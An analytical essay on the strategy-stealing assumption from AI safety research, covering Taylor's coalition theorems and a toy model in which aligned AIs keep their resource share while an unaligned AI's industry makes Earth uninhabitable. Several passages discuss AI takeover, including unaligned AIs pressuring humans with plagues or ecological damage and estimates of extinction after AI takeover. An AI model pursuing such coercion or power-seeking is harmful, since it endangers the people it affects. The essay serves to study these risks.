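# The strategy-stealing assumption and the protection of a habitable Earth

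## The claim that a share of resources secures a share of the future

The strategy-stealing assumption is a claim from AI safety research about who will shape the long-run future once AIs plan better than people do. If some AIs work for humans and others pursue their own goals, the assumption is that the first group can copy whatever the second does to gain money, territory or computing power. Neither group should then pull ahead, and each should keep roughly the share it started with. Paul Christiano named the claim in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum.

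Paul Christiano's "The Strategy-Stealing Assumption" opens with a case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He wrote that one might then hope for at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up going to things humans like. Whether the same reasoning protects a habitable Earth is a separate question, because the air is not divided into shares that people own.

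In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This requires only that the AI try. An AI that buys apples because it believes its owner wants them is aligned even if the owner turns out not to, and an aligned AI can also make moral and psychological mistakes. An unaligned AI pursues a goal that no human gave it or would endorse, such as making paperclips, the standard example, which Christiano used in an interview with Filan (2021). The definition doesn't restrict what the owner may want, so an AI that faithfully runs a heavily polluting smelter for someone who wants one is aligned.

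In this argument, resources are whatever gives an actor leverage, such as computers, land, minerals, energy and money. Influence is "flexible" when its holder can decide later how to use it. Humans need this flexibility more than a paperclip-making AI, whose goal is already fixed, because people have not yet worked out what they want in the long run. A plan copied from the AI therefore serves them only if it yields something they can keep and use later. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses "power" to mean roughly the same thing as flexible influence, and assumes that humanity starts with 100% of it. In that account, people who want to keep their power can lose it only if they first make the mistake of giving some up irreversibly.

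*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* compares AI, which might make everyone richer, with the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Humans have the same reason as Americans to watch their fraction of influence over the future as well as their short-run wealth.

The argument also assumes a multipolar world, in which there are several powerful AI-run actors and none controls the rest. If a single AI controls everything, or if every AI is unaligned, humans have no AI to copy strategies for them.

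### The assumption and the reasons for it

If humans hold 99% of resources and an unaligned AI holds the rest, the human side can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group gathers influence the way the AI does, all hundred players should do equally well on average, so the human groups together can expect 99% of the influence over the future. Jessica Taylor had already proved a version of this for games whose payoffs always add up to one, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*.

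The step depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that can capture a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying, though Wei Dai complained in comments on the post that the word makes some people think of literal theft.

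Christiano had no clean proof that the real world works this way, but he had reasons for thinking it plausible. The simplest is that if an unaligned AI finds a profitable way to trade, an aligned AI can make the same trades and keep the profits. Most ways of gathering resources can be copied like this. Some strategies depend on allies, as when an AI prefers to work with partners who share its values. A group can copy such a strategy only if its own values are at least as common, so a minority cannot copy it from a majority.

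He also expected groups with different preferences to eventually reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. Until then, they have a motive to make changes that help one party and harm none, though he allowed that bargaining can break down. Which efficient outcome they reach depends on how much weight each set of preferences carries. In his view, present decisions do little to change what is possible in the long run, because that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet influence. People today therefore affect the far future mainly by shifting the weights or by causing extinction.

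The claim that a share of resources secures a share of the future is reasonable for the universe as a whole, but much weaker for a single planet. A century of careless industry could make Earth's air unfit to breathe and still leave the universe's total resources almost unchanged, since the stars would remain.

Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption a good approximation that "isn't really true" and listed eleven ways it can fail. Alignment may be so hard that unaligned AIs think better than aligned ones, an advantage nobody can copy. It may be easier to build AIs and institutions for goals whose success is easy to check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals. Human goals are often complex and hard to check. Humans are fragile, and an AI may threaten to destroy what they value. In the comments he added that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like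 a good idea at the time, a failure he thought the post should have included.

The strategy-stealing assumption can be false in general and still help to sort problems, because each way it fails is a problem to fix. Some readers concluded instead from the same list that an assumption that fails in so many ways is more or less false and not worth anyone's time, which seems too quick. Christiano told Wei Dai that he had meant it as a premise for argument, so that someone defending an alignment scheme could say that the AI leads to an acceptable result under this assumption.

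Wei Dai next pointed out that the assumption, as stated, concerns only influence. Getting from influence to an acceptable result takes a second premise, that the universe and human values are such that holding the influence is enough. He suspected that people, sometimes including himself, slipped back and forth between the two. This point matters more for the fate of the Earth than the dispute over the word, because a ruined Earth could make the second premise false even if the first held perfectly.

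### Where the name comes from

Strategy-stealing began as a proof about board games. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagons. White tries to connect the top and bottom, and Black tries to connect the left and right sides. Piet Hein invented the game in 1942, and John Nash reinvented it at Princeton in 1948. Nash is also credited with noticing that the first player can always win, and *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, by Lagarias and Sleator, explains the proof.

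A full Hex board always contains a winning path for one of the players, so the game has no draws. It is also finite, so one player must have a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player. Then the first player can put a stone anywhere, pretend that its cell is empty, and from then on follow the second player's winning strategy with the board reflected. If the strategy calls for a stone in the pretend-empty cell, the first player plays in another empty cell and pretends that that cell is empty instead. The extra stone can only help, so the first player wins as well. But the two players cannot both win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one.

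The proof works because each player in Hex can do what the other can do, and an extra stone never hurts. Bonnet, Jamain and Saffidine (2016), in *On the Complexity of Connection Games*, found that Nash's approach carries over only to a limited extent to Twixt, Havannah and Slither, three other games about connecting pieces. Lagarias and Sleator studied a reversed Hex, in which the player who completes a path loses. The board, stones and moves are the same, but it is no longer obvious whether an extra stone is an advantage, and the first player can force a win only when the board has an even number of cells on each side.

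This proof establishes that a winning strategy for Hex exists but doesn't show what it is. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) showed that for a class of games that includes Hex, finding a good first move is in general "PSPACE-hard", a level of difficulty at which computer scientists expect no fast method to exist.

Christiano's version keeps the symmetry of the Hex argument, but it has many players, who all act at once, and no winner. A group with a given share of resources gets about that share of the influence, so a group with 1% stays near 1% and a group with 99% does not end up with everything. The strategy that the first player steals in Hex turns out not to exist, whereas an aligned AI has to find a real strategy and carry it out. Wei Dai doubted that it always could, because the people in charge of an aligned AI may fail to understand a subtle plan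 and so fail to copy it. Christiano replied that the aligned AI can search for plans by whatever procedure the unaligned AI used. This works to the extent that good plans for a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, translate into good plans for gaining flexible influence, and he agreed that this translation is the real content of the assumption.

The AI version also depends on something like the rule about the extra stone. Copying a rival's moves is safe only if those moves do not harm whoever makes them, which is usually true of buying land or earning money but false of much heavy industry.

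### Goods that come in shares, and the air

Economists use the terms "rival" and "excludable" to describe the difference between a bank balance and the air, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates them with everyday examples. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Once Bob has eaten a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it, as a landowner can with a fence. Streetlight is non-excludable because if Bob pays for a lamp outside his house, he cannot stop his neighbour from walking home by its light.

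The third term is external cost, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the example of a home owner who lives near a factory's smokestack and is exposed to the smoke, but may never have bought anything from the factory. The factory's owner considers the direct costs and the profit but not the neighbour's losses, and so produces more than the total costs justify.

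Money, land, minerals and computers are rival and excludable, which is why a group can hold 99% of them and why Christiano's bank account is a good example. Clean outdoor air is neither rival nor excludable, because one person's breathing leaves plenty for others and nobody can reserve a share of it. But the atmosphere can absorb only so much waste. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* lists it among the resources that people could once treat as non-rival but have since damaged, and classes atmospheric carbon dioxide as a global "public bad".

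A bad is the equivalent of an excludable good if people can protect themselves from it. Polio was a public bad until a vaccine made that possible. A sealed habitat might likewise protect people from foul air, but it would not preserve habitability, which means the physical conditions (temperature, air, water, sunlight and food) that let *unprotected* humans live on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia's point that nobody can opt out of a public good applies to foul air for anyone outdoors. People differ in how much pollution they will tolerate, but everyone who shares the same air gets the same amount, whatever they own.

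External costs also give reason to doubt Christiano's expectation that everyone ends up at an efficient outcome. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties involved can often bargain such costs away. A landlord might pay the factory to emit less smoke and recover the money in higher rents. Helbling writes that this requires clear property rights, low bargaining costs, and no uncertainty or one-sided knowledge. The atmosphere has no owner, and he judged private bargaining over it unfeasible. He was writing about human firms and governments, and advanced AIs may prove far better at making and checking deals, so his judgment may not apply to them. But the AIs would still have to reach the efficient outcome by agreement, because holding a large share of resources does not secure it.

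Suppose that an unaligned AI builds a fleet of factories because it wants what they make, with no plan to hurt anybody. Aligned AIs can match it factory for factory, and their owners keep their share of the world's industry, income and territory. The strategy-stealing assumption then holds exactly as stated. But all the factories send their smoke into one atmosphere. Everyone can breathe, including people who own nothing, as long as the total stays low enough. If it goes too high, no unprotected human can, and the owners of 99% of the factories cannot set aside 99% of a breathable atmosphere for themselves.

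## The proof that a majority can keep its share

Jessica Taylor proved that a majority can keep its share, but only for an abstract game in which the players divide a fixed total. The result seems obvious if aligned AIs match an unaligned AI factory for factory, but it is less obvious when many players act at once. Her proof takes a few lines and gives exact figures for how large a majority has to be and how much it can count on.

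### The game

In Taylor's game, n players divide one unit, which represents power over the future. Each player picks one action from the same list. Each player's share depends only on these actions and on X, a fact about the world that nobody knows when choosing. No share can be negative, and the shares always add up to one, so she called this a unit-sum game.

The unknown fact comes from Taylor's earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree about which. They can buy solar panels that absorb green light or panels that absorb blue. An AI buying panels for an undecided owner can copy the split in what everyone else buys. If 60% of all panels absorb green, it spends 60% of the owner's budget on green panels and 40% on blue. An owner with a tenth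 of the world's panel budget then has a tenth of each kind, and produces a tenth of the energy whichever colour the sun turns. The AI doesn't have to predict the colour, as long as it can estimate the beliefs its rivals are acting on. Taylor thought the same method would work for rivals' patience (how much they care about the near future compared with the far future) and for their views on which parts of the universe to settle first.

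The game also has to be symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares, and nobody else's share changes. A player's share then depends on its own actions and the other players' actions, but not on which player it is.

Taylor's formula for symmetry contains an error that matters when there are three or more players. Ham (2011), in *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games*, found the same error in a 1986 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. For example, say three players change places, so that player 1 becomes player 2, player 2 becomes player 3 and player 3 becomes player 1. If player 1 had chosen action b and the others action a, player 2 should now be the one choosing b. The faulty formula gives player 1's payoff to player 2 but has player 3 choose b. In a unit-sum game, this would make every player's share exactly 1/n whatever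 anyone did, leaving nothing to prove. The error doesn't affect Taylor's theorems, because her proofs use only the ordinary idea that players who exchange actions exchange shares.

Players can also form coalitions. A coalition's policy assigns a probability to each combination of actions its members could take. For example, the members might toss a coin and all play red on heads and blue on tails. Members of the same coalition can coordinate their random choices this way, but different coalitions randomize independently.

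### Why copying works

Theorem 2 in Taylor's post applies to a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one. The minimum is half the players for k = 2, two thirds for k = 3 and three quarters for k = 4. Given the policies of everyone else, such a coalition has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X turns out to be.

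The proof treats all m opponents as a single group. They make up at most 1/k of the total, so the coalition has at least (k − 1)m members and can form k − 1 groups of m players each. Any members left over may do as they like.

Each of these groups adopts the opponents' policy. If that policy involves random choices, each group makes its own random choices with the same odds. The groups have to do this separately, because if they all used the same random result, they would all act alike and only the opponents would be choosing independently.

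The game now contains k groups of equal size, counting the opponents, and all of them choose independently by the same rule. Exchanging any two groups changes nothing, so each must expect the same share, e. Their combined share, k × e, cannot be more than one, because all the shares in the game add up to one and the leftover players cannot have a negative share. The opponents therefore expect at most 1/k, and the coalition expects the rest, which is at least (k − 1)/k. The same reasoning holds for every possible X, because each group has made the same bets about X as the opponents.

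With 100 players, the guarantee works out like this:

| Players in the coalition | Opponents | Groups the coalition can form | Players left over | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99% |
| 75 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 67 | 33 | 2 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 66 | 34 | 1 | 32 | 50% |
| 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | nothing |

Christiano's example is a coalition of 99. A coalition of 75 also divides evenly, into three groups the size of its 25 opponents, so it is guaranteed its full proportional share. The guaranteed share drops abruptly between 67 and 66, because a coalition of 66 faces 34 opponents and would need 68 players to form two groups of that size. It can form one group that does as well as the opponents, but the proof doesn't show how the other 32 players fare. A coalition of 30 cannot form even one group to match its 70 opponents.

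A better proof could not raise the 50% figure for every symmetric game. In some games, the 66 players can secure more than 50% if the 32 left over use the right strategy, but there are symmetric games in which nothing the 32 do will help.

### A majority that loses

One reader of Taylor's post first thought that Theorem 2 might be weaker than it seemed. Subtracting 1/n from every player's share makes the shares add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The theorem then appeared to mean only that a majority can always avoid losing. Taylor agreed that it gives a majority no more than its proportional share, which she found unsurprising. The reader then realised that a majority *can* lose a symmetric zero-sum game, so it can't always secure even that share.

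The counterexample is a game with only five players, who each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays 1, and those who chose the less common colour divide the money equally. Two players team up against the other three, and one of the two chooses red while the other chooses blue.

If the three all choose blue, four blue players pay 1 each to the only red player, and the pair finishes 3 ahead. If the three choose two blues and a red, three blue players pay 1 each and the two red players receive 1.5 each. The pair then pays 1 and receives 1.5, so it finishes 0.5 ahead and the three finish 0.5 behind. The three's only other options are the same two with the colours exchanged, so they lose at least 0.5 even if they see the pair's choices before making their own.

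In the five-player game, the majority of three loses because one of its members has no partner. The other two can play red and blue and do exactly as well as the opposing pair, but both pairs profit at the third member's expense. The majority may also split, since two of its members could agree to keep their winnings and leave the third with the whole loss. With seven players and the same rule, a coalition of four can choose two reds and two blues and beat the other three every time.

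Adding 1 to every player's payoff and then dividing by five turns this game into a unit-sum game. The three players, who are 60% of the total, end up with exactly 50% of the shares. Theorem 2 guarantees them that much, and in this game they cannot get more.

Adding colours extends the example to coalitions of other sizes. In a game with 100 players and 34 colours, 34 opponents can each choose a different colour, and the other 66 can then get at most half the total. The bound is therefore sharp, meaning that an argument from symmetry alone cannot guarantee 66% of the players more than 50% of the total. Real competition for resources may be less hard on a majority, since players in the colour game do worse when many others make the same choice.

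### What a minority can expect

Taylor's Theorem 1 is a worse result for small coalitions. For any number of players and any fraction, however small, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half the players can expect to take all but that fraction.

In her construction, each player names a number, for example from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number split the total equally. Ties go to the lower number. Suppose that 51 players out of 100 secretly draw a number at random and all name it. Their number must be the most popular. Each of the other 49 has a 1% chance of naming it, and one who does gets less than 2% of the total. Together, the 49 can expect less than 1% of the total. With a thousand numbers to choose from, they could expect less than 0.1%.

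The majority's policy works because 51 people follow it, so the 49 would gain almost nothing even by copying it perfectly. They would draw a number at random and all name it, and 99 times out of 100 it would be the wrong one.

The proof gives a minority of aligned AIs no protection. They might still keep their proportion in a particular game, such as one that pays every player the same regardless of what they do, but no theorem about symmetric unit-sum games in general can guarantee them anything. Theorem 2 applies equally to unaligned AIs, and would guarantee them two thirds of the total if they were 70% of the players. The guarantee falls from half the total for a coalition with exactly 50% of the players to nothing for one with 49%.

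The minority's position is slightly better if the majority cannot keep a secret. Taylor pointed out that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round. If the 49 players learned the number in time, they would name it too and collect 49%. The copying policy in Theorem 2 is less exposed to spies because players need to coordinate only within groups the size of the opposition, so against a single opponent, each of the other 99 can act alone.

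### When both sides can lose

The most disputed condition is that the total is fixed. Taylor acknowledged it in her post about the green and blue suns, where she said that humans' share of power would carry over into space unless someone damaged the world so badly, for example through a severe nuclear winter, that no human or AI could ever colonise space. She set such dangers aside, expecting them to be easier to deal with after thinking about the balance of power.

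In *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, Finnveden traced two of Christiano's eleven failures to this one condition. First, when the total can shrink, a group can bargain by threatening to destroy value. Second, some groups have little reason to protect the total. A group that wants others to have less can set about reducing it, and small groups can leave large ones to provide public goods, such as a lower risk of extinction, and benefit just as much.

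Wei Dai made the point with a small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A win is worth 3 to the winner, and if both lose they get nothing. A also values a win by B at 2, but B puts no value on a win by A. A moves first and can press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options with the odds in B's favour. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

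B would press, because pressing is worth 1.8 (a 60% chance of 3) and passing is worth 1.5. A can work this out. Passing is worth 1.2 to A (a 60% chance of 2) because B would then press, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Both players have the same button, but A has more to lose if nobody wins, and B wins without pressing it.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that if alignment were almost completely solved, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for people who care chiefly about resources in the very long run. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Wei Dai answered with a race in which two players each own half of one galaxy and can burn part of their share to win more of a second. In equilibrium, each burns half of its share and they split the second galaxy evenly, so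 each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of the whole one it could have had. Greenblatt doubted that burning more would win more, because he believed a tiny fraction of resources could send out a vast number of probes at nearly the maximum possible speed. He added that he had not looked into this seriously.

Greenblatt may well be right about distant galaxies, but the race is still a useful check on Taylor's theorem, because the two players keep equal shares throughout while a quarter of the total disappears. Her proof adapts easily to a total that can shrink. The k groups still expect equal amounts, so a coalition that copies its opponents gets its fraction of whatever remains. Copying does not stop the total from shrinking and may make it shrink faster.

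For Taylor's guarantee to hold for a real majority of aligned AIs, five conditions have to be met:

1. The total stays the same whatever the players do. War, threats and waste can move shares around but cannot make the whole any smaller.
2. The players are symmetric. The same action brings the same result whoever takes it, and a group with 99% of the resources can act as 99 players, each as capable as the opponent, as Christiano supposed in his example.
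3. The players value nothing except their shares. Finnveden objected that people also want to stay alive and to keep in touch with the rest of the world without going insane. A player that needs air to breathe can win its full share and still lose its habitable planet.
4. The coalition knows its opponents' policy. It does not have to foresee their exact moves, but Taylor acknowledged that it must know enough about their strategy to copy it. If small groups are better at spying on large ones than large ones are at spying on them, a majority is badly placed to find this out.
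5. The coalition can copy the policy from a different position. Taylor called this a major problem, because the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as where an actor is. If an unaligned AI buys up the land around its own port, a group far inland has to find some equivalent purchase. She suggested treating each "action" in the game as a method for turning one's circumstances into a plan, but she did not know how to read a rival's behaviour as a method that others could use, and she left the question open.

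## How aligned AIs can keep their share and lose the planet

Taylor's theorem is about players who want nothing except a large share. People also want a planet they can live on, and one extra term in the payoffs is enough to represent this. An unaligned AI values only s, its share of the total. The aligned AIs, acting together for their owners, value

s + V·H

Here s is the aligned side's share of influence over the future. H is 1 if Earth stays habitable and 0 if it does not, and it is the same for everyone. V is what a habitable Earth is worth to the owners, measured as a share of all influence. If V is 0.2, they would give up a fifth of all influence to keep the planet habitable.

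The theorem still holds for s, so 99 aligned players out of 100 can expect a share of at least 99% if they copy their opponent. Their full expected payoff is therefore at least 0.99 plus V times the probability that Earth stays habitable. But the theorem sets no minimum for that probability, which could be zero.

Two of the conditions behind Taylor's guarantee fail once the payoffs include H. The aligned players now value something besides their shares, and the total is no longer fixed, because the two sides' payoffs add up to 1 + V if Earth stays habitable and to 1 if it does not. The game is still physically symmetric, since a factory's smoke does the same damage whoever owns the factory. But if Earth becomes uninhabitable, the aligned side loses V and the unaligned AI loses nothing.

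### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers shows how aligned AIs can keep 99% of the world's output while Earth becomes uninhabitable. The world has 100 equal blocs, each initially producing one unit of output a year. Aligned AIs run 99 of them and an unaligned AI runs the other. A bloc can build harmful industry, which doubles its output every year, or harmless industry, which increases its output by half every year. Earth becomes uninhabitable when the blocs' combined harmful output reaches the planetary limit of 1,000 units a year. A bloc's share is its fraction of total output.

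If the unaligned AI builds harmful industry and all 99 aligned blocs copy it exactly, harmful output starts at 100 units and has to grow only tenfold to make Earth uninhabitable. At one doubling a year, this takes 3.3 years. Each bloc then produces 10 units, so the aligned blocs still have 99% of the total, but their owners have nowhere to live.

The aligned blocs could also build only harmless industry. The single polluter then makes Earth uninhabitable by itself once it has grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten years. In that time, the aligned blocs grow from 99 units to about 5,630 and the polluter grows from 1 unit to 1,000, so the aligned share falls to about 85%.

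The unaligned AI could abstain too, which makes four possible outcomes:

| | Unaligned AI pollutes | Unaligned AI abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned blocs pollute** | Earth uninhabitable after 3.3 years, aligned share 99% | Earth uninhabitable after 3.3 years, aligned share 99.6% |
| **Aligned blocs abstain** | Earth uninhabitable after 10 years, aligned share 85% | Earth stays habitable, aligned share 99% |

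These are the shares at the moment Earth becomes uninhabitable. An aligned side that had avoided the faster industry until then would no longer have a habitable Earth to protect, so it could switch to that industry and keep its 85%.

The unaligned AI does better by polluting, whatever the aligned side does. It gets 1% instead of 0.4% if the aligned side pollutes, and 15% instead of 1% if the aligned side abstains. The aligned side's best reply is also to pollute, because it then keeps 99% instead of 85%. It loses the planet either way, so H is 0 in both cases and the size of V doesn't affect the choice. If each side follows its own interest, both therefore pollute, which is the top left outcome in the table.

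If no one polluted, the unaligned AI would have the same 1% as when everyone pollutes, and the aligned side would have its 99% and a habitable Earth. Universal pollution is therefore inefficient in the economist's sense, because the aligned side could be better off without making the unaligned AI worse off. Christiano expected groups to move towards efficient outcomes eventually, and the obvious way to do so here is to agree not to pollute. But the unaligned AI could end up with as much as 15% by secretly breaking the agreement, so the aligned side would need a way to enforce it.

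Copying can help if the aligned blocs use it as a threat. Suppose they abstain from polluting for as long as the unaligned AI does, and make it clear that they will pollute as soon as it starts. If they notice quickly, the AI can expect about 1% whether it pollutes or not. It then has no reason either to start or to refrain, and a small payment might persuade it to refrain. The threat is believable because copying is the aligned side's best reply once it considers the planet lost. But it is an odd threat to rely on, since carrying it out would make Earth uninhabitable almost seven years sooner.

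Those extra years are the main reason to abstain even when the unaligned AI does not. Suppose abstaining raises by q the chance that someone stops the polluter in time, and let V be the value the owners place on a habitable Earth relative to all the influence there is. The aligned side gains q × V and gives up at most 0.14 of total influence, the difference between 99% and 85%. If the owners value the two equally, V is 1 and abstaining is worthwhile when q is above 14%. If V is 0.1, even certain rescue in the tenth year would not make up for the lost share. Owners who care mostly about distant galaxies might have a V that low, but people who expect to live on Earth presumably would not.

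### How much time a larger majority buys

A larger aligned majority leaves the polluter with less industry to start from. If the aligned blocs abstain and the world's initial output is still 100 units, the dates are:

| Aligned share at the start | Polluter's initial output | Earth uninhabitable after | Aligned share by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 units | 4.3 years | 22% |
| 90% | 10 units | 6.6 years | 57% |
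| 99% | 1 unit | 10.0 years | 85% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 units | 13.3 years | 96% |

Each tenfold cut in the polluter's share delays the loss of a habitable Earth by 3.3 years, the time the polluter's output takes to grow tenfold. Raising the aligned share from 90% to 99.9% means removing 99 of every 100 units of polluting industry, and it gives the owners less than seven more years on the planet. That extra time may be valuable, but no aligned share below 100% makes Earth safe in this model.

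Similarly, if Earth could withstand 10,000 units instead of 1,000, every date in the table would be 3.3 years later. A tenfold error in the planetary limit therefore matters less than it might seem, as long as the polluter keeps doubling its output.

The planetary limit applies to total harm, not to any bloc's share of output. If every bloc's output rises tenfold, nobody's share changes, but the total harm is ten times as large. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* discusses relative shares, using the example of two investment firms that start with $50 each. One doubles its money every year and the other triples it, so the faster firm eventually has nearly all the wealth. The slower firm can keep its share by copying the faster firm's strategy, but this does nothing to keep the total under a limit, and in the toy model the total reaches the limit sooner.

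The same essay considers what happens if humanity accidentally gives 10% of its power to an AI that uses it all to make paperclips. It treats the loss as limited to 10%, because making paperclips gains the AI no more power. That is a fair conclusion about influence, but the damage to a planet can exceed the polluter's share of power. In the toy model, a polluter that starts with a tenth of the world's industry makes the whole Earth uninhabitable in less than seven years.

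The outcome depends on whichever actor is least willing to hold back. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which is mainly about worlds where misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. If some of those AIs want rapid industrial growth and others don't, perhaps because they dislike change, he expects it to happen anyway unless the AIs coordinate or the reluctant ones fight. The aligned blocs in the toy model are in the position of the reluctant AIs, with the advantage that they start with most of the industry.

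### When the planet survives

The polluter's growth might level off. Suppose a bloc can expand its harmful industry only to 20 units before it runs out of ore or customers. A single polluter would then stay far below the 1,000 units that would ruin Earth. Its share would rise for a little over four years, pushing the aligned side down to about 97%, and then fall as the harmless industry kept growing. But if all 100 blocs copied it, their combined harmful industry would pass 1,000 units before any of them reached its ceiling. If the ceiling for each bloc is below 10 units, Earth survives even if everyone pollutes. If it is 1,000 units or more, a single polluter is enough to ruin Earth. Anywhere in between, Earth survives one polluter but is lost if everyone copies it.

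Harmful growth would also level off if harmless industry became the better investment. The unaligned AI builds whatever increases its share fastest, so it would build harmless industry if that doubled every year while harmful industry grew by only 50%. *A Rough Perspective* similarly describes technical work on climate change as making it as cheap as possible not to emit greenhouse gases. If harmless industry only matched the growth of harmful industry, the aligned blocs could abstain from harmful industry without losing any of their share, but the unaligned AI would have no reason to prefer one kind to the other.

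Damage can also heal, as when rain washes soot out of the air. The toy model ignores this because it counts only the current year's harmful output. Suppose instead that damage accumulates and nature removes half of it each year. If harmful output holds steady, the damage settles at twice the yearly output, and Earth is safe if it can bear that much. If output doubles every year, healing at this rate reduces the accumulated damage by only about a third and delays the loss by about seven months. No fixed rate of healing can keep up with steady doubling, so either the rate of removal has to grow as fast as the harm does or the harm has to stop growing.

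The remaining possibility is that someone stops the polluter. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagreed with Greenblatt and considered it unlikely that explosive industrial growth would kill humans passively and incidentally, because they would fight back. This is a strong objection to the toy model, in which 99 blocs watch one polluter for ten years and only build cleaner factories. Owners who understood the numbers would surely try something else, and they would start with 99 times the polluter's output.

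If they wait, their advantage falls to about 38 to 1 after 3.3 years and to less than 6 to 1 by the time Earth becomes uninhabitable. Whether 38 to 1 is enough depends on how hard it is to shut down a defended industry, and on whether people agree in time that it is dangerous. Fighting back is also a different remedy from copying. If Levin is right, the majority's willingness to use force saves the planet, and its share matters because it provides the means to use that force.

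The single sharp limit is the model's crudest feature. Real damage to air, water and food would probably come in stages and give some warning, which would make someone more likely to act. The model also has industry doubling every year for ten years, which multiplies it about a thousandfold. The model can't show whether real industry could grow that much, or would need to, because that depends on physics and engineering.

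### Recklessness

Christiano described eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and the one he called recklessness is closest to this problem. Some productive strategies risk ruin. An agent that is indifferent to ruin can use them freely, so it may gain influence faster than a cautious agent, which cannot copy them without accepting a risk it cares about. The polluter in the toy model gains influence this way when its share rises from 1% to 15% while the others abstain.

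In a related item on human fragility, Christiano pointed out that an AI could gain an advantage over people by threatening to release an engineered plague, or by wrecking the ecosystems they depend on. He added that the advantage might go the other way, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. If the unaligned AI's machines broke down at a lower level of pollution than people can tolerate, it would have its own reason to stop polluting. However, the AI in Christiano's item does the damage to weaken or pressure humans, while the polluting AI has no such purpose and would act the same way if Earth were uninhabited.

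*A Rough Perspective* proposes that when an AI gains power from something humans cannot survive, humans copy the way it thinks instead of its actions. This could help an aligned AI find better plans, including better plans for clean industry. But if the harmful industry really does grow faster, an aligned AI that reasons exactly like the polluting AI will discover this too, and will still have to choose between faster growth and a habitable planet.

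Christiano did not think recklessness was a big deal, because he expected it to be much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Wei Dai replied that deliberate killing then deserved its own place on the list, since some people want to end all life to stop suffering and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. He considered this problem similar to recklessness and fragility, but perhaps worth listing separately.

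His argument compares deliberate killing with accidents, but side-effect damage is neither. An accident might not happen, and a careful operator can make it less likely. In the toy model, the polluter runs its factories exactly as intended, and anyone who knows the growth rate and the limit can work out when Earth will become uninhabitable. It also matters little that killing everyone on purpose would be easier, because an AI that only wants a larger share has a reason to build factories but may have no reason to kill anyone.

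Christiano's view still has some merit. An AI that could build a thousand times its original industry could probably also make a very dangerous weapon, as could many others in the same world. If one of them wanted everyone dead, it would not have to wait ten years. Side-effect damage therefore adds most to the danger when AIs are indifferent to people and few of them want to kill them, which is how paperclip makers are usually imagined.

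Greenblatt's rough estimates in Redwood Research's notes suggest that indifference could be the larger danger. If misaligned AIs have taken over, he put the chance of human extinction from industrial expansion at 15%, and from AIs that actively want to kill people at about 4%. He guessed a 5% chance that the violence of the takeover itself would cause extinction, assuming that industrial expansion had not already killed everyone. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The figures describe a world in which the AIs hold effectively all the power, so they do not carry over to one where aligned AIs hold 99%. They are still a reason to doubt that side effects can be ignored on the grounds that deliberate killing is easier.

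Christiano was also discussing extinction, which is narrower than the loss of a habitable Earth. Redwood Research describes an AI that cares very slightly about people and keeps them alive in a shelter while it boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere. Humanity would survive, but H would still be 0.

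## How industry could make Earth uninhabitable, and at what scale

The toy model's planetary limit of ten times the world's initial output is arbitrary. Humans need a tolerable temperature, sunlight, oxygen, fresh water, farmland and an environment free of poison. Industry can damage all of these, and the real limit depends on which fails first. Using up the oxygen would take far more industry than overheating the planet, and money can secure some of these conditions but not others.

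### What an owner can fence off

Farmland is easy to own because a landowner can guard it and keep factories off it. EcoResilience Initiative, in *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, argued that even depleted soil can grow food indefinitely if farmers add fertiliser, water and lime. Industry is more likely to ruin farmland by building on it than by depleting its soil. Solar panels laid edge to edge yield roughly 40 watts of electricity per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying 100 times the world's present energy use would therefore take about 50 million square kilometres of panels, which is a third of all land and about as much as farms and pastures now occupy.

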